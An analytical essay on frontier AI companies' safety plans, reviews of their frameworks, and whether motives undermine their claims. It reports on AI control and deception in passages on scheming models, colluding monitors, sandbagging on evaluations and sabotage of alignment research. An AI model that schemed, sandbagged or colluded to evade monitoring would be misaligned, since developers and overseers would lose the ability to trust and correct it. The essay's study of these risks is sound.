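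Shah and colleagues use the term "approximate continuity" for the assumption about jumps that Ruthenis found convenient. It doesn't limit how much models can improve in a month. The assumption would still hold if AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year and models improved by ten years' worth. It also allows some surprises, but a model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Surprises must be rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable expense. They must also affect only narrow skills, because a model that suddenly improves at one skill will probably still lack another that a complicated attack requires.

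The evidence for continuity is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who found that scores on broad tests were predictable across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also looked for tasks on which models had leapt from guessing to more than 90% accuracy, and found only a few. One was a set of arithmetic word problems, on which GPT-3 improved this much after a more than tenfold increase in training compute. But an error of 20 points could be the difference between a model falling short of a danger threshold and passing it. Shah and colleagues also point out that users could discover a technique that makes a released model much more capable, which would spread abilities that nobody had tested.

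To judge whether AI research could speed itself up, they use a growth model from economics. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *c*. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, λ the benefit from extra research effort, β the rate at which new ideas become harder to find, and θ a constant. Then

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

The growth rate keeps rising if λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimate for several other fields was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. So runaway acceleration is possible but unproven, at least in this model, which ignores the need to run experiments and any growth in computing power.

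Continuity is less reassuring if progress speeds up that much, because people need calendar time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to speed up safety research too. They expect it to speed up safety research and other AI research about equally for now, since both involve building datasets and running experiments, but they say the longer-term balance is hard to predict.

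The paper also gives other conditions for blocking misuse. Blocking misuse works only if other frontier developers do it too, because an attacker can switch to a less secure model. It also depends on dangerous abilities arising in large models at a few companies, not in combinations of cheap parts that anyone could rebuild.

One of the paper's judgments already looks dated. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns while running, partly because models were poor at picking up new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as an example of a test for this ability. Models have become much better at these puzzles since the paper came out, which weakens the case for postponing the work, though it doesn't prove that models' goals will drift.

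### How the conditions combine

Google DeepMind's plan seems to need at least five things to go right. Developers have to keep using today's methods, abilities have to grow without large jumps, amplified oversight has to work on models more capable than their supervisors, safety research has to keep pace, and rival companies have to adopt comparable protections. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these is 90% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is

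0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. But they may not be independent. If they either all hold or all fail, the probability is 90%. If no two of them ever fail together, the five separate 10% chances of failure add up to 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that everything holds. So five confident-sounding estimates are compatible with anything from a coin toss to near certainty.

For this plan, the answer is probably above 59%, because some of the conditions would tend to fail together. For instance, a sudden jump in ability would also make it harder for amplified oversight to work and for safety research to keep up.

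Both sides can misuse this arithmetic. A defender can call each condition likely without multiplying the probabilities, though five independent conditions must each be about 98% likely for the plan to have a 90% chance of success. A critic can split the plan into ten conditions, give each one 90%, and conclude that the plan has a 35% chance of success. A fair estimate judges each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, which often makes the later ones more likely. A plan can also fail without a catastrophe. If AI progress stalled, much of Google DeepMind's work would lose its purpose, but much of the danger would also go away.

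### Safeguards that fail together

With redundant safeguards, harm gets through only if all of them fail. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the answers and monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour, and each of these misses 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.2³ = 0.008

or 0.8%. If the same attacks defeat all three, the share is 20%, and the company has gained nothing from the second and third safeguards.

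Even a small overlap matters a lot. Suppose 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three safeguards share, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. For each to miss 20% overall, it must miss about 15.8% of the other attacks. The share that gets through is then

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.158³) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4%, nearly seven times as high as with full independence. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.1%. A company in this position should look for the shared weakness before it adds another layer.

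Shah and colleagues describe a case from 2018, when several research groups presented defences for image-recognition systems that all relied on hiding the mathematical signal attackers use to design their attacks. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the other. Someone who had stacked all seven would have been much less safe than they might expect with seven defences.

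Google DeepMind's two lines of defence can also both depend on amplified oversight. It supplies the judgments that developers use to train the model, and the most thorough monitoring may use it too, so its failure on very capable models would weaken both lines. Monitors that are AI systems may also be misaligned themselves and choose not to report a bad action, so Shah and colleagues want any safety case that relies on monitoring to hold up against such collusion. They also want the red team, which tries to break the safeguards, to be separate from the people who build them, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

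Access limits and monitoring, the second line of defense, can't fully replace the first, which is aligning the model itself. Google DeepMind expects that aligned AI systems may one day help align their successors. Those safeguards might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they wouldn't make it try its best at alignment research, and sabotage of new research may be hard to spot.

A safeguard can also be missing without anyone knowing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters), and it retroactively worsened its rating of one chemical and biological risk. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of attacks, 0.8% of attacks get through, but if one safeguard is off, 4% do.

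### Adequate by which standard?

Even with exact probabilities, readers would have to choose a standard for judging whether a plan is adequate. Some people want an absolute limit on the chance of catastrophe. Shah and colleagues note that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Showing that another country's bomb was more likely to ignite it would not have been enough. Others ask whether a company's plan leaves less risk than its rivals' plans, or whether the world is safer with the company than without it.

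An imaginary company's plan leaves a 2% chance that its own models will cause a catastrophe, while each rival's plan leaves a 5% chance. Without the company, the total risk from AI would be 12%, but its research and example bring this down to 10%. Someone who accepts at most a 1% risk will call the plan inadequate. Someone who compares it with rival plans will call it adequate, and so will someone who compares the total risk with and without the company. If the company also speeds up the race, as Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has done, and the total rises to 14%, its plan is still safer than any rival's, but the total risk would be lower without the company.

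Google DeepMind's paper does not set a ceiling. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold for "severe harm" open and say that society should decide the cases in between, according to its tolerance for risk. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report estimates both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that rivals exist. This helps readers, who can apply whichever standard they prefer.

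Judging companies against one another can let the total risk climb. If each company only has to be as careful as its rivals, one that loosens its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same, and all of them can stay "no worse than the others." But an absolute limit on risk can also lead to a bad result if the only company that respects it drops out and leaves AI development to the others.

### Reviews of the published frameworks

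The April 2025 paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its writers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares works, but they speak for themselves and not for the institute. They concentrated on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which they considered the strongest. They asked how well each framework manages known threats, improves understanding of the risks, and allows for threats that nobody yet understands. In a minefield, these would be like avoiding the mines you can detect, getting better at detecting them, and not stepping on the ones you can't detect.

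Most of the frameworks tried to manage known threats, but did worse on the rest. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They don't insist on precise numbers. An honest estimate could be very uncertain, and they say part of the reason to publish one is so that critics can argue about it.

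They also found that companies often wrote as if a test result settled what a model could do. Google DeepMind, for example, referred to models "reaching" a dangerous level when it could only mean models that its tests had found to reach it. This is more than a quibble about wording. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

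0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70) ≈ 0.04

or 4%. A framework that treats a pass as proof leaves this out, and the figure would be higher if the model could deliberately underperform.

Their best example of an internal contradiction comes from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic said it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but it also promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. That would require showing that the risk from persuasive AI was small, which is hard to do for an ability the company said it did not understand well.

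Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and they suspect that incentives explain many of the gaps. Readers can reject both views and still check whether a framework contains a risk estimate, without knowing whether a missing one reflects evasion, bias or an inability to produce it. The findings of the other reviews here don't depend on a theory of anyone's motives either.

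In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, published a broader review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the judgments.

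Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
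| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company could reach 54% by adopting only commitments that at least one competitor has already written down. The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, which suggests that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

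Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which supports one of Collman and colleagues' main complaints. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "acceptable". Companies often used phrases like "may consider" where they might have to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better for helping companies improve their own practices than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

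Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. A score of 34% does not mean a company has a 34% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the imaginary company with 54% might still leave too much risk.

### Whether a company could prove its models safe

Some people hope that companies will eventually have to make a high-assurance safety case, which is an argument that a model is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, detailed enough for others to audit. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt argued that this probably won't happen in time. As an example of a strict standard, he suggested keeping the existential risk from a company below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies could make such a case at less than 20% if, within four years, they build AI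 that outperforms the best human experts.

The company would first need security good enough to withstand the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt expected the available evidence to leave a lot of doubt about whether a model was scheming. He thought there was only about a 15% chance of getting evidence favourable enough to bring his estimate of scheming down to about 3%, which would still be twelve times his ceiling.

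The company might make up the difference by showing that it could contain a scheming model. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that cutting the risk tenfold in this way would be infeasible, at least without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive. He also estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first need good evidence that they weren't sabotaging the work. Google DeepMind would face the same difficulty if it used AI to align later AI.

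These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people already believed. His argument is stronger on the more general point that a model may be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that scheming will not be a problem has no way to tell in advance whether it will be.

Greenblatt would often want a company without a high-assurance safety case to continue if it were notably more responsible than its rivals, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from everyone else. So he can think that a plan falls far short of an absolute safety standard and still prefer that the company carry it out. He also predicts that companies wouldn't pause alone, but that is a prediction about their behavior, not about whether their safeguards would work.

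### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The reviewers of the published frameworks had to work from public texts. METR has read some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, and its reviews show that a company can reach a reasonable conclusion without supporting it well.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but criticised the reasoning in several places. Two months later METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted the conclusion but did not think that the report "adequately supports" it, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence there. That evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and its own earlier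 research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

If Anthropic was right about February's models but could not show why, the same methods might lead it to the same conclusion about a later model that is unsafe. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

How much a reviewer can check depends on access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers another part of Anthropic's reporting. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal August report, so they could test its argument more easily than the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

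METR investigated research speed in much more depth. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Using an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

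AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerned ability on well-specified tasks, which may improve faster than ability on messier ones.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic had a defence of its wording, since it thought the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to the twofold threshold.

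The line matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to meet a threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's review had only called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that the company had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the pace has doubled. A company that sets a threshold at a single number also needs a rule for what to do when the interval includes values on both sides of it.

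Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's work. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

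The finding also matters for Google DeepMind's plan, which treated self-accelerating research as a possibility to prepare for. That acceleration now seems to have begun at Anthropic. If so, the plan depends more heavily on safety research speeding up too, which METR's index of capabilities does not measure. Even well-informed people underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

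### Immaturity, revision and paperwork

Defenders of the companies can reply that risk management is immature in every young industry. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may explain the low scores, since their criteria come from industries with decades of practice. It is a good explanation for weak risk analysis, because nobody has good methods for that yet. It is a weaker excuse for not involving internal auditors, who are common in other industries. Even where immaturity fully explains a gap, it doesn't make the gap less dangerous. Airlines could improve by learning from crashes, but AI companies may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

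Another reply is that the companies mean to revise their plans. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to change as evidence arrives. That is reasonable for a problem nobody fully understands, and it would be unfair to judge their paper as a finished design. But revision helps only if developers are warned in time to act, so this reply depends on approximate continuity, one of the disputed assumptions. Revisions can also weaken a plan. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had diluted their commitments without clear justification, and they point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sensible adaptation unless companies publish and explain their changes.

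Defenders can also rightly say that a score for documents does not measure danger. A company may have better evidence than it publishes, as METR found when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about its February models even though the public case was weak. A company may also do less than its documents suggest. Anthropic, which had the highest score of the twelve, later disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. Reviewers need to look inside a company to tell which is the case.

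## When a motive counts as evidence against a plan

A company's motives sometimes count as evidence against its safety plan, depending mostly on whether readers can check the company's reasons for themselves or have to take its word. Outsiders who can't see a company's evidence can usually see its motives, and may be tempted to rely on those instead. But a critic would go too far in arguing that nothing Anthropic's staff publish about safety is worth reading because they will grow rich from more capable models.

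### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the reasons for it. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named one form of this mistake Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a child, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father says so only because he is a man. The father's claim is true regardless of why he made it.

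Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. He may be thinking wishfully, but nobody can find out by studying his psychology. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis says the only way is to "work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, psychology may help explain the mistake. Lewis objected to people who assume there is a mistake and explain its causes without checking the sum.

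C.S. Lewis granted that all beliefs have causes, and counted a reason as a special kind of cause. A Bulverist, he said, tries to show that the other man has only causes while "we have reasons" (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). People on both sides of the argument about AI companies do this. A critic may think that executives trust their safety plan because they own shares, but that critics distrust it because of the evidence. An executive may think that critics are frightened or want attention, but that the company has data. Even if each is right about the other's psychology, they still have to examine the plan.

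### Fair and unfair charges of bias

An argument that attacks the speaker is called an *ad hominem*. Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that introductory logic books typically treat it as a fallacy, and call it "circumstantial" when it blames a position on self-interest or dogmatic bias. According to Scientific American, however, the philosopher Douglas Walton saw such fallacies as corruptions of good arguments and thought that an attack on someone's character can be legitimate when character is relevant to the issue.

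Walton also used the labels differently. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency between a speaker's position and the speaker's own conduct or commitments. They treat bias as a separate, almost opposite charge: that the position fits the speaker's interests too well. Soares accuses Anthropic's leaders of inconsistency when he says their behaviour makes little sense given their stated beliefs. Ruthenis came closer to a charge of bias in calling one of Google DeepMind's assumptions "rather convenient".

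Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives four questions for testing a charge of inconsistency:

- Does the evidence show a real inconsistency?
- Can the speaker explain it?
- Does the speaker's argument depend on the speaker's credibility?
- Does the critic conclude that the speaker is less credible, or that the claim is false?

His standard example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly ask whether the parent is sincere, and the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive. But any evidence the parent has shown the child of what smoking does to the lungs is as good as it would be from a non-smoker. A child who concludes that smoking must be harmless has answered the last two questions wrongly. Those questions are just as useful for testing a charge of bias.

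Krabbe and Walton discuss bias through an argument about acid rain. Wilma says that reports of the problem are exaggerated and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she hasn't mentioned. They think Bob's point is useful, but they notice that if Wilma had said acid rain was serious, he could have criticized her for that too, by asking why she was helping to cause it.

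Dario Amodei is in much the same position. If he says the risk from AI is small, people can point out that he has a company to protect. If he says it is large, people ask why he is building the technology, or suspect him of wanting rules that would hold back competitors. A critic who would count either answer against him can't claim to have learned anything from his answer.

Krabbe and Walton's solution is to require Wilma to answer Bob's charge, while making sure that she can. She might admit that her view is what people would expect from a coal company director, then point to an independent agency that reached the same conclusion. Anthropic can similarly point out that METR agreed with its conclusion about the risk from its February models, though this only helps with readers who consider METR independent. Krabbe and Walton are more worried by poisoning the well, a harsher attack in which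 the critic says that someone is too dogmatic or dishonest for anything they say to count. The person accused can't answer that charge, because their answer would be dismissed too.

A critic also needs a good reason to think the speaker is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a tempting shortcut, which is to assume that you are right and conclude that people who disagree must be biased, since they are as clever and well informed as you are. Anyone can use this reasoning against anyone, including people who know far more, and someone who relied on it would never have to change their mind. A critic would be using this shortcut if they inferred that Google DeepMind's researchers are biased simply because the researchers are more optimistic than they are.

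Ballantyne prefers evidence that doesn't depend on who is right. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without appealing to your own, because parents tend to be poor judges of their children's playing. But if he is also a professional contest judge, with training that helps him avoid favouring his own students, being Aksel's father is no longer enough reason to discount his opinion.

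By this standard, a critic of an AI company should have reason to think that a motive tends to bias judgments of this kind, that the person making them has the motive, and that nothing known to the critic counteracts it. The experiments on auditors and hired agents support the first point, and a shareholding or a job may establish the second, but critics often skip the third. Possible correctives include Carlsmith's dated record of his views and an outside reviewer with access to the evidence. Ballantyne concludes that good reasons to dismiss people who disagree with us will be rarer than we would like. He also notes that a biased person may still be right, because bias is only a tendency to err.

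### How a belief can lose its support

Despite Lewis's warning, the origin of a belief is still relevant. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason for it. An explanation such as "you just believe that because you work there" is more worrying, because it gives a cause that doesn't seem to be a reason.

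Discovering a cause like that can undercut a belief, which means removing its support without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Suppose an engineer is confident in a safeguard because every test result on her screen was good, and then learns that a software fault would have hidden any failed tests. She should become much less confident, but she hasn't learned that the safeguard fails, because there may have been no failed tests to hide. She would need the full results to find out. If she had also tested the safeguard herself with different software, that evidence would be unaffected.

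Motivated reasoning can work like the faulty screen, by making some facts easier to notice and remember than others. But the engineer knows that the software hid failures, whereas someone who learns that she owns shares knows only that her judgment may have been biased. The shares are a reason to recheck how she reached her conclusion, but they undercut it only to the extent that they probably influenced her. Philosophers disagree about how much confidence people should lose on learning that their reasoning may be faulty, and White, among others, has argued against some of the more sweeping answers.

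### Reasons that readers can check

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who later debated Amodei, explained why a speaker's authority matters less once listeners have the speaker's arguments. The same reasoning applies to motives. Experts tend to believe true things because the truth leaves evidence and the experts respond to it. Their belief is therefore a clue to evidence that a listener hasn't seen. A listener who has seen all the evidence and understands it no longer needs the clue. In probability theory, the evidence "screens off" the expert's belief:

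P(claim is true | evidence, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | evidence)

Suppose a company says that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, and publishes the requests, the model's answers and the grading rules. A competent reader can rerun the test and check the figure without knowing what result the engineers hoped for. Readers can also ask whether the threshold in a halt rule is too high without knowing why the company chose it.

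The formula assumes that readers have all the evidence, and they rarely do. A motive can affect what a company leaves out even if everything it publishes is accurate. Suppose a useless safeguard passes any one test by luck 10% of the time, and the company tries 20 different tests. The probability that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. A reader who sees only the successful test might find no fault in it and still be badly misled. Knowing that the company wanted a pass is a good reason to ask how many tests it ran. Once the reader has the full list, the motive has nothing more to contribute.

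Readers also need enough skill to judge the evidence. Someone who can't follow an argument about whether a model is hiding its abilities is partly relying on the author's competence and honesty, even if they have the full text. Experts are more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument omits. So motives still matter a little in most real cases, though a strong argument can easily outweigh them.

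People may give motives more weight than they deserve. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who has just heard how much an executive's shares are worth may find a sound technical argument less convincing, even if they can't find a flaw in it.

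### When readers have to take the company's word

Readers can't follow Lewis's advice to work through the sum if they aren't allowed to see the accounts. Readers of safety plans are often in this position, either because the company has redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative, or because the conclusion rests on an internal judgment that the risk is acceptable. The company's claim is then testimony, and its value as evidence depends on how often the company would say the same thing if it were false.

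The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk from a new model is low. The company says that it is low. The reader believes that the company would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is low becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83

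or 83%. Now suppose that bias makes the company much readier to see what it wants to see, so that it would call the risk low 80% of the time even when it wasn't:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The statement now moves the reader only from 50% to 54%.

| How often the company says "low" when the risk is not low | Reader's belief that the risk is low, after hearing it |
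|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 28% | 77% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

In the last row, the company would say the same thing just as often whether or not it was true, so its statement is worthless as evidence. The reader is back at 50% and has no reason to go lower, because bias makes testimony less informative but doesn't make it evidence of the opposite. A critic can fairly observe that "they would say that anyway", but it doesn't follow that the risk is high, and the critic should believe whatever the other evidence supports.

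A company's statement is evidence against its own truth only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false. Suppose a company seldom discusses safety unless it is in trouble. It issues a reassurance 60% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when the risk is high, because worried employees have started talking to journalists. A reader who was 50% confident that the risk was low should drop to about 43% after hearing the reassurance. This can happen, but a critic would need evidence that the company behaves this way, and a shareholding doesn't show that.

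The second row of the table adds eight percentage points to the rate of false reassurance, which is roughly the gap in approvals between the two groups of auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. Nobody knows whether the effect in an AI company is smaller or larger. If it were about that size, the company's word would lose some of its value but keep most of it. Readers who treat any conflict of interest as a reason to ignore a company are assuming that the company belongs near the bottom of the table.

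A biased company's bad news is more informative than its good news. The company that calls a high risk low 80% of the time admits to it the other 20%. If it would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, an admission should take the reader's belief that the risk is low from 50% down to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20

or 20%. Anthropic's admission that its alignment and security weren't good enough for its next generation of models therefore deserves more weight than a reassurance would have. That holds only if the company would rather not have said it. Someone who thinks that warnings help Anthropic to win investors or favourable laws should expect more false alarms, and discount the admission accordingly. Before adjusting for a motive, readers have to decide which way it pushes.

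An outside evaluator helps most when the company's own statements are the weakest evidence. Suppose the biased company and an evaluator who has seen the redacted evidence both say that the risk is low, and that the evaluator would say so only 20% of the time if the risk weren't low. If their errors are independent, the reader should be about 85% confident that the risk is low, compared with 83% based on the evaluator's statement alone. If the evaluator depends on figures that the company selected, their errors aren't independent, and the evaluator's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

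### When the company's judgment is part of the plan

A company's motives affect how far readers should trust what it says about its plan, and they can also affect whether the plan works. If the plan sets a fixed rule, such as a promise to halt if a model passes a particular test, outsiders can inspect the rule whatever the company's motives. But a plan can also leave the decision to people. Their judgment is then one of the safeguards, and if a motive biases that judgment, part of the plan is faulty.

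Suppose two companies have identical written safety plans. At each, one new model in ten is too dangerous to release, and the test results are always ambiguous enough to need interpreting. Fair-minded executives at the first company recognise 90% of the dangerous models, so 1% of its new models (0.1 × 0.1) are dangerous and get released. Executives at the second company badly want to launch and recognise only 70%, so the share there is 3% (0.1 × 0.3). Someone who would accept at most 2% should call the first company's plan adequate and the second company's inadequate.

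The executives at the second company needn't have lied or broken a rule. The plan required them to use their judgment, and they did, so the failure shows that the plan was inadequate. Anyone who calls the plan adequate is predicting that these executives will recognise danger when they see it. Their incentives are evidence about whether they will, so asking about their motives isn't a genetic fallacy.

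OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans leave much to judgment, since each company's leaders make the final decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which shows that informed people can read the same threshold differently. Kunda's research suggests that wishes have the most influence in such cases, but the disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic was biased.

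To make this argument against a particular plan, a critic should identify the decision that bias could affect, explain why it is likely to be close, and check whether anyone without the same stake could correct it. Bias matters little if the test results are clear or if an outsider can block the release. Replacing executives' discretion with fixed rules would leave less room for bias, but a rigid threshold can be set in the wrong place, and executives with discretion can stop a model that is dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. A company could allow its executives to be stricter than the rules but not more lenient.

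### Testing a convenient assumption

Google DeepMind's assumption that AI will improve without large jumps is convenient for the company. If it is true, developers can keep building more capable models and correct their safeguards along the way. If a reader has only the researchers' word for the assumption, and thinks they would say the same thing 80% of the time if it were false, their word should make the reader only slightly more confident that it is true. To conclude that it is false, the reader would need evidence that large jumps are likely.

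Shah and colleagues published their evidence and cited its sources, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' word alone. Suspicion can help readers decide what to check, such as how the researchers chose the tasks they examined for sudden leaps, and whether other tasks would have revealed more of them. The answers would come from the data and would be the same whether a Google employee or a critic looked for them.

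People may also have expected gradual progress before that belief was convenient for them. Those who expect it will naturally design a plan around testing and correction, and may be more willing to work at an AI company. The assumption then suits the plan because they built the plan on it. Sudden jumps would suit people who want to halt AI development, since a jump that nobody could prepare for is one of the best reasons to stop, but how AI develops doesn't depend on what is convenient for either side.

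Bias becomes relevant again when Google DeepMind applies the assumption, which allows for rare, narrow surprises. If a new model suddenly becomes much better at something, someone at the company has to decide whether the jump is a tolerable exception or a sign that the assumption has failed. A researcher who wants training to continue has a reason to call each jump an exception. So even if the assumption is true today, the plan could fail because the company is slow to notice when it stops being true. Google DeepMind could reduce that danger by writing down now how large a jump, and on which tests, would mean the assumption has failed.

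## How mixing the questions weakens criticism and defence

Public critics of AI companies are usually short of space and trying to persuade, so a single sentence may accuse a company of lying, fooling itself and having a bad plan. The company can then refute the weakest of these charges and seem to have refuted them all. Defenders make a similar mistake when they answer doubts about a plan by vouching for the people behind it.

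### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement attacks the company in three sentences that contain at least six claims. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

| What the signatories claim | What kind of claim it is |
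|---|---|
| Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of it or that it could put too much power in a few hands | Insincerity, if they mean that Anthropic doesn't believe its warning. Inadequacy, if they mean that racing is too dangerous. |
| It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public | Neither, without further evidence. Honest companies also advertise what they are proud of. |
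| It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | "Quietly" suggests insincerity, and "weakened" suggests inadequacy. |
| It has lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | A claim about motive. The rules might still be good. |
| It "is not a safe AI company" | Inadequacy, with no level of acceptable risk. |
| It is recklessly trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good" | Bias, if Anthropic believes it serves the greater good. Insincerity, if it doesn't. |

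None of the six is about compliance, since a company that weakens a pledge openly and then keeps the weaker one has broken nothing.

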